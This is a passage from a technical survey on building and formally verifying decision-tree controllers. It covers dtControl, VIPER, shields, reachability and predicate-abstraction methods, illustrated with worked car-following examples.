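MaxFreq produced trees with fewer than ten inner nodes each for five controllers, calculated from the number of leaves (a tree has one fewer inner node than leaves). Axis-parallel tests were enough for all five. Oblique tests from logistic regression made some trees smaller and others larger.

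Most of the reduction came from the freedom to discard actions. The vehicle and aircraft controllers had only one action per state, so MaxFreq had none to discard, and the aircraft tree has one leaf for every 4.7 states. Discarding actions at random does not work. For the cruise controller, random choice produced a tree with 382,737 nodes, more than the number of states in the table, while MaxFreq produced one with three nodes.

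The researchers also learned about the controlled systems from the small trees. The ten-room heating tree tests the temperature in only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten. The other eight could still warn the operator that the building no longer behaves like the model. The cruise tree decelerated when the car ahead was far away, which led the researchers to a bug in the model. Such behavior doesn't always indicate a bug, because MaxFreq can choose braking even where the table also allows acceleration, so the full set of allowed actions is needed to tell whether the model is at fault.

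In their later paper on dtControl 2.0, Ashok and colleagues concede that the three-node cruise tree performs very badly. It slows the car to the model's minimum velocity of −6, so the car ends up driving backwards. The specification covers only the car in front, so the proof would still hold if the reversing car hit something behind it.

Discarding actions can also prevent a controller from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot must reach a charging station, and in some state the table allows it to wait or move. Either action is acceptable if the robot eventually moves, but a tree that keeps only "wait" leaves it there forever. Ashok and colleagues recommend synthesising the table so that every allowed action makes progress towards the goal.

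### Better tests for the same table

A tree that keeps all the allowed actions avoids these problems, but it needs good predicates to stay small. dtControl 2.0 therefore lets an expert suggest them. For the cruise controller, with *u* as the car's own speed and *v* as the speed of the car ahead, the expert might enter the template

*d* + (*u* − *v*) · *p* > *q*

and list 0, 5 and 10 as possible values of *q*. The program tries all three and finds a suitable *p* by curve fitting. The expert can also give complicated tests a lower priority, so that the program uses an oblique test only if it is, say, twice as good as the best axis-parallel one. If part of the finished tree is hard to read, the expert can rebuild that part with different settings.

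The 11-node cruise tree mentioned earlier, which keeps every allowed action, came from expert knowledge of this kind. Whether the car may accelerate depends on the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s² from now on. The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, then brakes at the same rate until both cars have reached the minimum velocity. Accelerating is safe if the remaining gap is large enough. This calculation produces the quadratic test quoted earlier, with its terms 3*v* and −5*u*.

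Jüngermann and colleagues used support vector machines instead of an expert's template to find their quadratic tests. A support vector machine separates two groups of points by the straight boundary with the widest margin. If one adds the squares and products of the variables as extra variables, a straight boundary in the larger space can be a curve in the original one. For example, the car's boundary *d* = *c*²/8 is a curve when one plots *d* against *c*, but a straight line against *c*².

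dtControl 2.0 also improved the trees that keep only some of the allowed actions. Its new measure of mixture takes into account that two states can share a leaf if they have at least one allowed action in common. On seven of the controllers from 2020, this made five trees smaller and left two unchanged. The truck's tree shrank from 42,561 nodes to 31,499, which is still far too many to read.

### Merging repeated subtrees

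Large trees often contain the same subtree many times. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, use diagrams that store each repeated subtree once and let several branches lead to it. The earlier example of a majority vote among seven sensors needs 69 tests as a tree but only 16 as a diagram, because the diagram merges all branches with the same counts of "yes" and "no" answers so far.

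The method starts from a dtControl tree. It puts the predicates into a fixed order that every branch must follow, which makes identical parts easy to find, and then searches for an order that keeps the diagram small. The new order can create impossible branches, such as one where the gap is under 10 metres but not under 40, and the method removes these. The final step, called care-set reduction, simplifies the diagram further by changing the answers for states that are not in the table.

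Across 25 controllers, the diagrams had on average 16% fewer inner nodes than the trees. The ten-room heating controller, with all its allowed actions, had 8,648 inner nodes as a tree and 344 as a diagram, and the traffic controller went from 6,286 to 2,350. Eight diagrams were the same size as the tree, and some were larger, by up to 46%. The fixed order can add many nodes. For one protocol that manages access to a shared resource, it increased the number from 85,685 to 1,304,402, and the later steps reduced it to 72,192.

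Having fewer nodes may not reduce an assessor's work. Many paths in a diagram can lead to the same end point, so the end point's region may consist of many boxes instead of one. The assessor has to check each box against the requirement or use a program that does so.

### Learning the safe states from counterexamples

All these methods need a finished table, which is impossible to write down if the model has infinitely many states. Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, learn a decision tree for the set of safe states directly. They treat control as a game in which the controller tries to stay in safe states and the environment tries to force it out. The tree's leaves say only whether a state belongs to the proposed set. A second program, the teacher, checks four conditions:

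1. The set contains all starting states.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. Wherever the controller moves, at least one move stays in the set.
4. Wherever the environment moves, every move stays in the set.

If a condition fails, the teacher returns a counterexample, and the learner builds a new tree that takes it into account.

In Neider and Markgraf's example, a robot stands on an infinite line and moves one unit left or right at each turn. The controller moves it from positions in [0, 1), [2, 3) and so on, and the environment moves it from the positions in between. The robot starts in [0, 1) and must never go below 0. The learner's proposal [0, 1) fails because the controller has to leave it. The next proposal, [0, 2), fails because the environment can push the robot from 1 to 2. The proposal [0, 3) passes all four checks, although it contains infinitely many positions.

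Harper and Winfield's objection to induction does not apply here, because safety depends only on the teacher's final check. But the tree does not name actions, so the running controller also needs the model to work out which of its moves stay in the set.

### Giving up some optimality

A tree that matches its table exactly has to handle every state, including those the machine almost never reaches. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, allow the tree to make mistakes as long as they have little effect on the overall result. Their models are Markov decision processes, in which a state and an action fix the probabilities of the next state. Let *V** be the best possible result from the starting state, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal, and let *V* be the result with the tree in control. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tree must satisfy

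|*V* − *V**| ≤ ε.

The tool first computes *V** and an optimal controller, and can add other equally good actions. It then discards states where the choice hardly matters, including those the controller never reaches and those where even the worst decisions would reduce the result by at most ε. It builds a tree from the remaining states and stops splitting early where most of them have the same action. For trees with fewer than 50 nodes, it also tries replacing inner nodes with leaves and recalculates *V* each time. If the final tree misses the tolerance, the tool starts again with more cautious settings.

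In one example, a robot crosses a grid on a hillside to reach a repair site, and on each move it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The exact tree from dtControl 2.0 has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without loss, and allowing a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to five. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, most of which had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. Taking the best result from 12 configurations, they count how many trees have at most 15 nodes:

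| Tolerance ε | Models with at most 15 nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, 18 trees consist of a single node, in some cases because the problem was easier than it looked. For one self-stabilising protocol, dtControl 2.0 built a tree with 1,317 nodes, but no tree is needed because every possible sequence of decisions leads to the goal with probability 1.

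The tolerance is an absolute difference, so it needs to be set carefully for safety-critical machines. If the best controller has a collision on one trip in a million, a tolerance of 0.01 would permit a tree with about 10,000 collisions per million trips, and even a tolerance of 0.000001 would permit twice as many collisions as the best controller has. The guarantee also covers only runs from the starting state. In a state the tree doesn't cover, its output may be an action that isn't available, and the controller then picks an available one at random.

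### Showing what follows from an action

A tree made from a permissive table shows which actions are allowed, but not why the others are forbidden. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that explanation for shields. A shield is a table of allowed actions that restricts a learned policy to those actions while the policy runs. The policy is usually a neural network, and it remains unreadable even with the shield in place.

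The shield is based on the risk of each action, which is the probability of a safety violation within *h* steps if the machine takes this action now and the safest available actions afterwards:

risk(*s*, *a*, *h*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · risk(*s*′, *h* − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. An action is safe if its risk is at most a threshold that the user chooses. Rieder and colleagues then explain the shield with three kinds of tree:

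- A risk tree sorts states into safe (every action is safe), critical (only some are), dangerous (none is) and unsafe (the violation has already happened).
- An action tree shows which actions the shield permits in the states of one critical or dangerous leaf.
- An execution tree shows possible runs that begin with a forbidden action and end in a violation.

When the following car is 12 metres behind the car ahead and closing at 8 m/s, the risk tree would output "critical" and the action tree would permit only braking. The execution tree for coasting would have a single branch, in which the gap after one second is 4 metres and the closing speed is still 8 m/s. The car then brakes, but it would need 8 metres to avoid a collision, and the cars collide 0.6 seconds later.

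If chance is involved, the program adds the most probable bad runs to the execution tree until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In one test, where a robot crossed a frozen lake with holes, the threshold was 0.075. The execution tree for one forbidden step north contained runs with a total probability of 0.08, which was enough to justify the ban.

Rieder and colleagues also built shields for simulated motorway driving and for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The sizes of the trees are in nodes:

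| Task | States in the shield | Single tree | Risk tree | Action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

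A person needs only the risk tree and one action tree to understand one decision, but an assessor checking the whole shield needs an action tree for every critical or dangerous leaf. For the three-lane motorway with variable speed, the risk tree has 57 nodes and therefore 29 leaves. If 13 of those leaves need an action tree of average size, these trees would have about 586 nodes, more than the single tree they were meant to simplify.

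### Where the proof stops

The proof behind any of these trees is only as reliable as the model it uses. In the cruise model, no car brakes harder than 2 m/s². If both cars are driving at 12 m/s and the car ahead makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it stops after 9 metres, while the following car, braking at 2 m/s², needs 36. The gap must therefore be at least 27 metres to avoid a collision. In the model, two cars that start braking together at the same speed keep their distance, so a much smaller gap counts as safe. A reader can find this assumption in the tree only by tracing the numbers in its tests back to the braking rates.

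States outside the table are a further problem. The algorithm leaves out every state in which no action is certain to be safe, but a tree still gives an answer there. This tree chooses an allowed action for every entry in the car's table above:

```
if d < 20:
    accelerate
else if c < 6:
    accelerate
else if d < 40:
    brake
else:
    accelerate
```

The tree's first leaf is consistent with the table, because every entry with a gap under 20 metres has a closing speed of zero. But if another car cuts in 12 metres ahead at a closing speed of 12 m/s, as in the earlier example, this tree accelerates. The collision is unavoidable, but braking would make it less severe. A full table would rule out this leaf because it has entries for the speeds in between, but it would still not cover the states from which a collision is certain.

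Care-set reduction deliberately uses this freedom. For one controller in the comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues, it reduced the diagram from 3,828 inner nodes to 1,200 by changing answers outside the table. These changes do no harm if the machine can never reach the states they affect. But another car cutting in, or a sensor error, can put the following car in such a state at any time.

A designer can close this gap by adding the missing states to the table, each with its least harmful action, before building the tree. The shields of Rieder and colleagues do this for dangerous states, permitting only the lowest-risk action. The larger table may require a larger tree. Alternatively, the software can check whether the current state is in *W* before using the tree, and switch to an emergency routine if it is not. The assessor then has to examine that routine separately, because the synthesis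 proof does not cover it.

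## Trees learned first and proved safe afterwards

Most learned trees are not derived from a table of actions already proven safe. To prove such a tree safe, an assessor has to analyse the finished tree together with a model of the machine it controls, because a car controlled by a tree can still hit the one ahead even if every individual decision in the tree passes its checks.

### A collision without an obvious mistake

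The repaired car-following tree meets its requirement in all six leaves. Suppose it controls a car that comes up behind a slow lorry at a closing speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h). The tree selects "coast" until the gap falls below 40 metres, and then it selects "brake". Matching the lorry's speed takes 20²/8 = 50 metres, so the car starts braking too late. Braking at 4 m/s² over 40 metres lowers the square of the closing speed by 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and the car hits the lorry at

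√(20² − 320) = √80 ≈ 8.9 m/s.

No leaf looks wrong on its own. Coasting 45 metres behind another vehicle is reasonable at most closing speeds, and braking at 39 metres is the best action available in the tree. The 40-metre threshold is enough for closing speeds up to 17.9 m/s, but that limit doesn't appear in the tree, so a reader can find it only by calculating the braking distance.

### A proof for the car

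Let *W* be the set of states with closing speeds up to 20 m/s from which braking can still prevent a collision. If the gap *d* is shrinking, it must be at least *c*²/8, where *c* is the closing speed. If the gap is constant or growing, it only needs to be above zero. If *W* is an invariant set of the closed loop, no run that starts in *W* ends in a collision.

The thresholds also have to allow for the time between measurements. If the controller measures every 0.1 seconds, a car coasting at a closing speed of 20 m/s covers 2 metres before the next decision. It must therefore start braking at 52 metres instead of 50. The engineer replaces 40 with 52 in the tree and checks, leaf by leaf, that every state in *W* leads to another state in *W*:

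| Leaf region | Action | Smallest gap after 0.1 s | Largest gap needed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* < 10 | brake | reserve unchanged | – |
| 10 ≤ *d* < 52, *c* > 5 | brake | reserve unchanged | – |
| *d* ≥ 52, *c* > 5 | coast | 50 m | 50 m |
| 10 ≤ *d* < 20, 2 < *c* ≤ 5 | brake | reserve unchanged | – |
| 10 ≤ *d* < 20, *c* ≤ 2 | accelerate | 9.8 m | 0.6 m |
| *d* ≥ 20, *c* ≤ 5 | accelerate | 19.5 m | 3.4 m |

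The reserve is *d* − *c*²/8, the gap that would remain after braking to the lorry's speed. In 0.1 seconds of braking, the gap shrinks by 0.1*c* − 0.02 metres and the closing speed falls by 0.4 m/s. The new reserve is

(*d* − 0.1*c* + 0.02) − (*c* − 0.4)²/8 = *d* − *c*²/8,

which equals the old one. The closing speed also stays at or below 20 m/s, because the tree accelerates only at 5 m/s or less. So *W* is invariant. With the old threshold, the third row would contain 38 metres and 50 metres, and the proof would fail at exactly the leaf that causes the collision.

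With a reserve of zero, the two vehicles would just touch, so a designer would add a margin. The new threshold is also too cautious at low speeds. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the car brakes from 52 metres, although about 5 would be enough. Replacing "*d* < 52" with the algebraic test "*d* < *c*²/8 + 0.1*c*" would avoid this, and the same proof would then hold for any closing speed.

This proof was short because a person who knew the physics supplied *W*. For a learned tree with hundreds of leaves and more variables, usually nobody knows a suitable set in advance, so a program has to search for one.

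### How VIPER trains a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known attempt to learn a tree and then prove something about it. VIPER trains the tree to imitate a neural network that has already been trained.

Simply recording the network and fitting a tree to the recording works badly. The tree makes a small mistake, which takes the machine to a state the network never visited, and the recording contains no advice for that state. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

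1. Let the network control the machine and record each state with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on the recording.
3. Let the tree control the machine and collect the states it visits.
4. Label these states with the action the network would have taken, and add them to the recording.
5. Train a new tree and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and his co-authors ran 80 rounds of ten games each. The loop itself comes from an older method called DAgger. VIPER's addition is to draw training states with a probability proportional to the cost of a mistake:

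weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where the minimum runs over all actions *a*. Here *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the network acts from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if the machine first takes action *a* and the network acts after that. The weight is therefore what the worst action would cost. If the following car is 200 metres behind the lorry and closing slowly, one wrong action costs almost nothing. In the earlier example at 12 metres and 8 m/s, coasting for one second makes a collision certain, so the tree should get this state right even at the expense of many harmless ones.

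An artificial example in the paper shows that simply counting an imitator's mistakes can be misleading. An agent walks along a corridor, and the expert collects the full reward by going left and taking a turning near the end. One imitator copies every step except the turning and earns nothing. Another goes right all the way and disagrees with the expert at nearly every step, but collects only a slightly smaller reward.

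For a version of the method with a suitable learning algorithm, Bastani and his co-authors prove that the loss compared with the network grows in proportion to the length of the run times the weighted training error. The corresponding bound for DAgger has an extra factor, the most that a single mistake can add to the loss, which can itself grow with the length of the run. They acknowledge that standard tree learning doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, so for trees the weighting is a heuristic.

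It worked well in their experiments. This table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score in Pong:

| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Going from 20 points to 21 made the VIPER tree six times larger. Simpler tasks needed much smaller trees. In a toy version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes lasted the full 250 steps. For cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, a tree with a single test earned the maximum score of 200. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

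### What Bastani and his co-authors proved

They verified correctness, stability and robustness. The running times above are for robustness, which was the only property they could check on the real game of Pong, because they had no model of how the game responds. They checked correctness on the toy version, in which a wall replaces the opponent.

In the toy game, the ball starts in the upper half of a screen 20 units high and moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. Bastani and his co-authors wrote the ball's movement and the tree's decisions over 40 steps as one formula. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, to look for a starting state from which the ball does not return to the upper half. Once the ball has returned, the same argument applies, so a check of 40 steps covers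 games of any length.

Z3 found such a start. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in ordinary test games. The extra node at the top of the tree, mentioned earlier, removed the fault. So did lengthening the paddle by one unit, which shows that engineers can sometimes repair the machine instead of the controller. After either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail from this start, but nobody could tell whether it failed from others.

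The result for cart-pole is much weaker. Bastani and his co-authors wanted to show that the pole never tips beyond a certain angle, but their proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, ten steps last a fifth of a second. They acknowledge both limitations and suggest finding an invariant set to avoid the time limit.

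A controller is stable if the machine it controls settles at its goal. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, even though both had perfect scores, since the score only required the pole to stay up. The researchers had to train another tree to imitate a classical optimal controller. This tree has one test and a linear formula in each leaf. Using a Lyapunov function, they proved in 3.9 seconds that the pole and cart settle if each of the four state variables starts within 0.03 of zero. The proof again uses approximate equations, though more accurate ones.

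The stability proof makes almost no use of the tree's branching and analyses only the formula in the leaf that contains the goal. As published, the method finds the region where that formula is stable and keeps the part inside the leaf. This is not quite enough, because a run can leave the leaf before it settles, and a different formula then takes over. Shrinking the stable region until it lies entirely inside the leaf would solve the problem.

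### Unrolling a run or following it step by step

Bastani and his co-authors used a technique called unrolling, or bounded model checking. The formula contains one copy of the controller and the machine for every time step:

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, π(*s*₀)), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, π(*s*₁)), …, *s*_T = *f*(*s*_(T−1), π(*s*_(T−1))).

The solver searches for a start *s*₀ that leads to a hazardous state within *T* steps. If it finds none, no run of up to *T* steps is hazardous. The answer is exact for the model, but the search can become enormous. A tree with six leaves allows 6³⁰, or about 2 × 10²³, sequences of leaves in 30 steps. The solver can exclude most of them in groups, but the remaining work tends to grow very quickly.

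Chang and colleagues, who rewrite neural controllers as exactly equivalent trees, measured how long a run can be before unrolling becomes impractical. In the mountain-car problem, a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. The solver exceeded a limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs longer than 38 steps for a network with a single hidden unit, and on runs longer than 64 steps for the equivalent tree with three leaves. For cart-pole, it could not handle any of their controllers beyond ten steps.

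Reachability analysis avoids the long formula. It computes a set containing every state the machine can be in after one step, then starts the next step from that set. Chang and colleagues enclose the states in a rectangle every one or two steps, so the solver never has to handle more than two copies of the controller. This let them analyse 200 steps of mountain-car and 25 of cart-pole. The speed-ups of up to 21 times mentioned earlier come from this method, and they were larger for networks with more layers. Rewriting a network as a tree took less than a minute. The two behave identically, so the network can still control the machine.

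The drawback is that the rectangles also contain states the machine cannot reach. Suppose the following car is exactly 60 metres behind the lorry, closing at anything from 10 to 20 m/s, and coasts for a second. The faster it closes, the smaller the gap becomes, so the possible states lie on a line from 50 metres and 10 m/s to 40 metres and 20 m/s. The smallest rectangle around this line also contains the impossible state of 50 metres and 20 m/s. Such extra states can accumulate from step to step until one of them is hazardous. An "unsafe" verdict may therefore be a false alarm, although a verdict of "safe" is still a proof.

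The mountain-car test was also narrow. It covered starting positions in an interval 0.01 units wide, compared with 0.2 in the standard problem.

### Between two measurements

Both techniques, as described so far, look at the machine only when the controller measures. A hazard can appear and disappear between two measurements. Suppose the following car measures once a second and is 0.4 metres behind the car ahead, closing at 2 m/s. It brakes, and after *t* seconds the gap is

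0.4 − 2*t* + 2*t*² metres.

After one second the gap is 0.4 metres again, so both measurements are positive. But after half a second the formula gives −0.1 metres, which means the cars have already collided.

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, present the first method that checks tree controllers at every moment. It works with sets of states and repeats two operations for each control period:

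1. Send the current set down the tree. If all its states give the same answer to a test, the whole set takes that branch. Otherwise, cut the set in two at the threshold and send each part down its own branch.
2. For each resulting part, which now has a single action, compute all states the machine passes through during the control period, and compare them with the hazardous states. The states at the end of the period become the next starting set.

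The second operation uses Taylor models, which describe a set of states by a polynomial and an interval guaranteed to contain the error. A Taylor model can follow curved motion more closely than a box, but the program reverts to boxes whenever a threshold cuts a set in two.

If all states at the start of a control period already lie inside sets that the program has examined, no new behaviour can occur afterwards, so the result holds for unlimited time. This method finds an invariant set automatically.

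Schilling and colleagues tested the method on trees that imitate neural networks:

| Machine | Nodes in the tree | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (drone with four rotors) | 177 | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum), two trees | 7 and 9 | 101 s and 113 s |
| Mountain-car | 9 | 7 s |

The proof that the quadrotor flies along its corridor without leaving it took 84 seconds or, according to the paper's text, 6.5 minutes. Either time is shorter than that of an earlier proof for the neural network, which had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and took between 10 and 59 minutes for each. For mountain-car, the program showed that every run reaches the top within 132 steps.

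The cart-pole proof is the most impressive because it holds for unlimited time. The tree moves the cart left if the pole leans or swings to the left by more than a small amount, and right otherwise. The program proves that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. But the repetition that makes the proof unlimited occurs only in the pole's angle and its rate of change. The proof does not limit the cart's position, so the cart might still run into the end of a real track.

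Schilling and colleagues also show that, without a time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a tree controller reaches its goal, even for a machine on which each action just adds a fixed amount to every state variable. Their proof turns such a machine into a computer. Two variables serve as counters, a third stores the number of the current instruction, and the tree looks up what to do next. The tree has no memory, but the machine's variables can store as much as a program needs. With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

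In practice, how hard a tree is to verify depends less on its size than on how often a set of states straddles a threshold and has to be cut. Every cut adds sets and makes them less precise. An early attempt failed to verify a cart-pole controller that starts with the pole hanging down and has to swing it up, which takes the machine through many more states.

### Grouping states by predicates

Another way to handle long runs is predicate abstraction, in which the program chooses a few yes/no questions about the state and groups together all states with the same answers. It draws an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second under the controller's action. If no chain of arrows connects a starting group to a hazardous one, the controller is safe for runs of any length.

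For the following car, "the state is in *W*" would be an ideal predicate. It creates two groups, and the table of six leaves shows that no arrow leads out of *W*. A worse choice, such as "the gap is at least 10 metres", produces a chain of arrows to a collision that no real run follows. When the program finds a chain that leads to a collision, it checks whether a real run matches it. If none does, it adds a predicate that separates the states it had wrongly grouped together, and starts again. According to *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), the main advantage over unrolling is that the solver reasons about only one decision at a time instead of a whole sequence.

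Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this to ensembles. Their controllers add up the scores that many trees give to each action and select the action with the highest total. To draw an arrow, the program must check whether the ensemble selects a certain action anywhere in a group. The check uses Veritas, a tool built for tree ensembles, but Veritas accepts only boxes, and the groups often have slanted edges.

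They solve this by adding more trees. Suppose they want to check whether the ensemble ever brakes in states where *d* − 2*c* = 10, where *d* and *c* are whole numbers. For each combination of *d* and *c* that violates the equation, they add a small tree that subtracts a large penalty from the score for braking. Braking can then get the highest score only where the equation holds, so Veritas can check this using boxes alone. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but most conditions in their problems involve only a few variables.

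Their test problems included a logistics task based on an application at Airbus, in which racks hold aircraft parts on their way between transport planes and a factory. Another asked whether a small robot would ever drive into a wall several steps ahead. They draw three conclusions:

- Veritas beat the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.
- The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural networks they imitated, with decisions of similar quality.
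- Neither their method nor nuXmv, an established general verification program, was better on every problem.

The second finding supports the earlier point that a program can check an ensemble even if no person can read it.

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) reports better results without predicates on the standard test problems. The state variables are bounded whole numbers, so the number of states is finite. The method stores sets of states exactly in binary decision diagrams, a yes/no form of the merged trees described earlier. It begins with the permitted starting states and repeatedly computes all successors under the ensemble's actions until it reaches a hazardous state or finds no new states. It works out the ensemble's decisions only for states it has reached, which saved a lot of time. The method verified more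 controllers than Jain and colleagues' method, and in less time, but as described it does not apply to continuous quantities unless they are first rounded to a grid.

These studies test whether a hazard is possible. Where chance is involved, an assessor may also want to know how probable it is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extends the technique to that question, so far for neural networks.

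### Training on the failures a proof uncovers

If a proof fails, an engineer can repair a small tree by hand, as Bastani and his co-authors did. *VESPA* automates the repair for larger trees, with up to seven levels of tests. It runs a three-stage loop that uses the failed proof as training material.

First, a program follows boxes of states through the closed loop. The thresholds of an axis-parallel tree split each box exactly into smaller boxes, so only the machine's motion introduces extra states. If a box reaches a hazardous state, the program traces it back through the actions that led there. For cart-pole it goes back ten steps, because training that starts when the pole falls would be too late to teach the tree anything. The tree then trains again, starting half of its practice runs from these dangerous regions and half from the usual starting states, and the program tries to prove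 the new tree safe.

To measure how much the dangerous regions contribute, the researchers also ran the loop with ordinary starting states only. In both problems the aim was a proof over 200 steps:

| | Original trees | Ordinary retraining | VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: steps proved safe, on average | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Cart-pole: average score (maximum 500) | 496 | 477 | 423 |
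| Mountain-car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

On cart-pole, VESPA needed two rounds of retraining to reach the level that ordinary retraining reached after ten. The verification program did not prove any cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory, which happened in 40 of 48 runs. The average score also fell considerably, perhaps because the retraining runs stopped at 200 steps while the score covers up to 500.

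On mountain-car, ordinary retraining already achieved most of the improvement. It too benefited from the verification program, whose result after each round determined whether the new tree was kept. The mountain-car proofs cover the whole standard range of starting positions, whereas those by Schilling and colleagues cover 30% of it.

The number of steps proved safe depends on the precision of the program as well as the quality of the tree. For some of the original cart-pole trees, the researchers divided the part of the starting region that led to the first violation into 16 pieces and checked each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece passed the step at which the first check had failed. For mountain-car, 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal, so false alarms were rare.

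VESPA's most useful result for an assessor may be that none of the six cart-pole controllers it selected, all with almost perfect scores, could be proved safe for 200 steps. One could be proved safe for only 27. Three of the six were trees extracted with VIPER, and one of these failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of finding such a start.

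All six controllers passed a check of the first ten steps, the length of the proof from 2018. The results show that ten safe steps are little evidence about the next 190. They do not refute the 2018 proof, which concerned a different tree and only the angle of the pole, while VESPA also counts the cart leaving the track as a failure. The unlimited proof by Schilling and colleagues is not directly comparable either, since their tree has only two tests and they set no limit on the cart's position.

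### What the model has to get right

Like the proofs behind synthesised tables, all these proofs are about a model of the machine. For the car, the proof with the threshold of 52 metres assumes that braking cuts the closing speed by 4 m/s every second. On a wet road the figure might be 3. If the car starts braking 50 metres behind the lorry at a closing speed of 20 m/s, it then hits the lorry at

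√(20² − 2 × 3 × 50) = 10 m/s,

which is faster than in the collision that the proof was meant to prevent. The proof also assumes that the lorry keeps a steady speed. If the lorry brakes at 2 m/s² while the car brakes at 4 m/s², the closing speed falls by only 2 m/s every second, and the car needs twice the gap for as long as both are moving.

The studies depend on similar assumptions about how the machine behaves. *VESPA* needs exact knowledge of how the machine responds, though it rounds every calculated limit outwards so that the computer's limited precision cannot make an unsafe tree appear safe. Bastani and his co-authors replaced the equations of motion with approximations. Schilling and colleagues used the full equations, but for a frictionless track and a quadrotor that carries out every command instantly.

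An engineer can make a proof less dependent on exact figures by giving the model a range of possible responses and requiring the tree to be safe for all of them. If the brakes of the following car can achieve 3 to 4 m/s², the safe set becomes *d* ≥ *c*²/6. At 20 m/s the car needs 66.7 metres, plus 2 metres to cover the time between measurements, so a threshold of 69 metres is enough. The leaf-by-leaf proof works as before, but the car now brakes earlier on dry roads too. The engineer still has to show through road tests that the brakes never achieve less than 3 m/s².

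## Tree size and control performance

A smaller tree is easier to read and verify, but a tree that is too small controls badly. The number of leaves a controller needs depends on the task and the method that builds the tree. Six to eight leaves can be enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated walking robot, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned less than half the score of the neural network it imitated.

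### Copying pilots and optimisers

The oldest way to learn a controller tree from data is behavioural cloning, in which one records an expert at the controls and trains a tree to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. In 1992, Claude Sammut and colleagues did this with people flying a simulated aircraft. Later reviewers, including Ivan Bratko, complained that cloned trees were hard to understand and failed when conditions changed slightly. Turnbull, Lawry and colleagues, in *A cloned linguistic decision tree controller for real-time path planning* (2016), also point out that a clone of a person can't be expected to fly better than that person.

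Turnbull and colleagues built a decision tree to imitate an optimiser that steered a simulated drone. The drone had to reach a target quickly while staying out of circular danger zones around missile sites. The optimiser can compute a nearly ideal path, but it limits how fast the drone can respond. The researchers recorded the optimiser's turns and trained the tree to reproduce them from six inputs: the distance and bearing of the target and of the two nearest zones.

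The tree is "linguistic" because its branches carry labels such as "about 5 minutes away" or "at 1 o'clock". Neighbouring labels overlap, so a state can follow several paths at once. Each leaf gives probabilities for seven possible turns, and the controller combines the leaves that the state reaches. When a zone lay straight ahead, simple averaging sent the drone through the middle of it, because turning left and turning right were equally good. Averaging only around the most probable turn fixed this.

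Deeper trees did not always perform better. On 100 test flights with two zones, trees with three levels did worst, but trees with six levels strayed further from the optimiser's path than trees with five, a sign of overfitting. Turnbull and colleagues chose four levels and put the maximum number of rules at 17⁴, or 83,521. The true maximum is 17³ × 10, or 49,130, because a path uses each input at most once and only three of the six inputs have 17 labels, while the other three have 10. That is still far too many rules to read. A state can also reach up to 16 leaves at once, although about four usually dominate, so an assessor can't approve the leaves one at a time.

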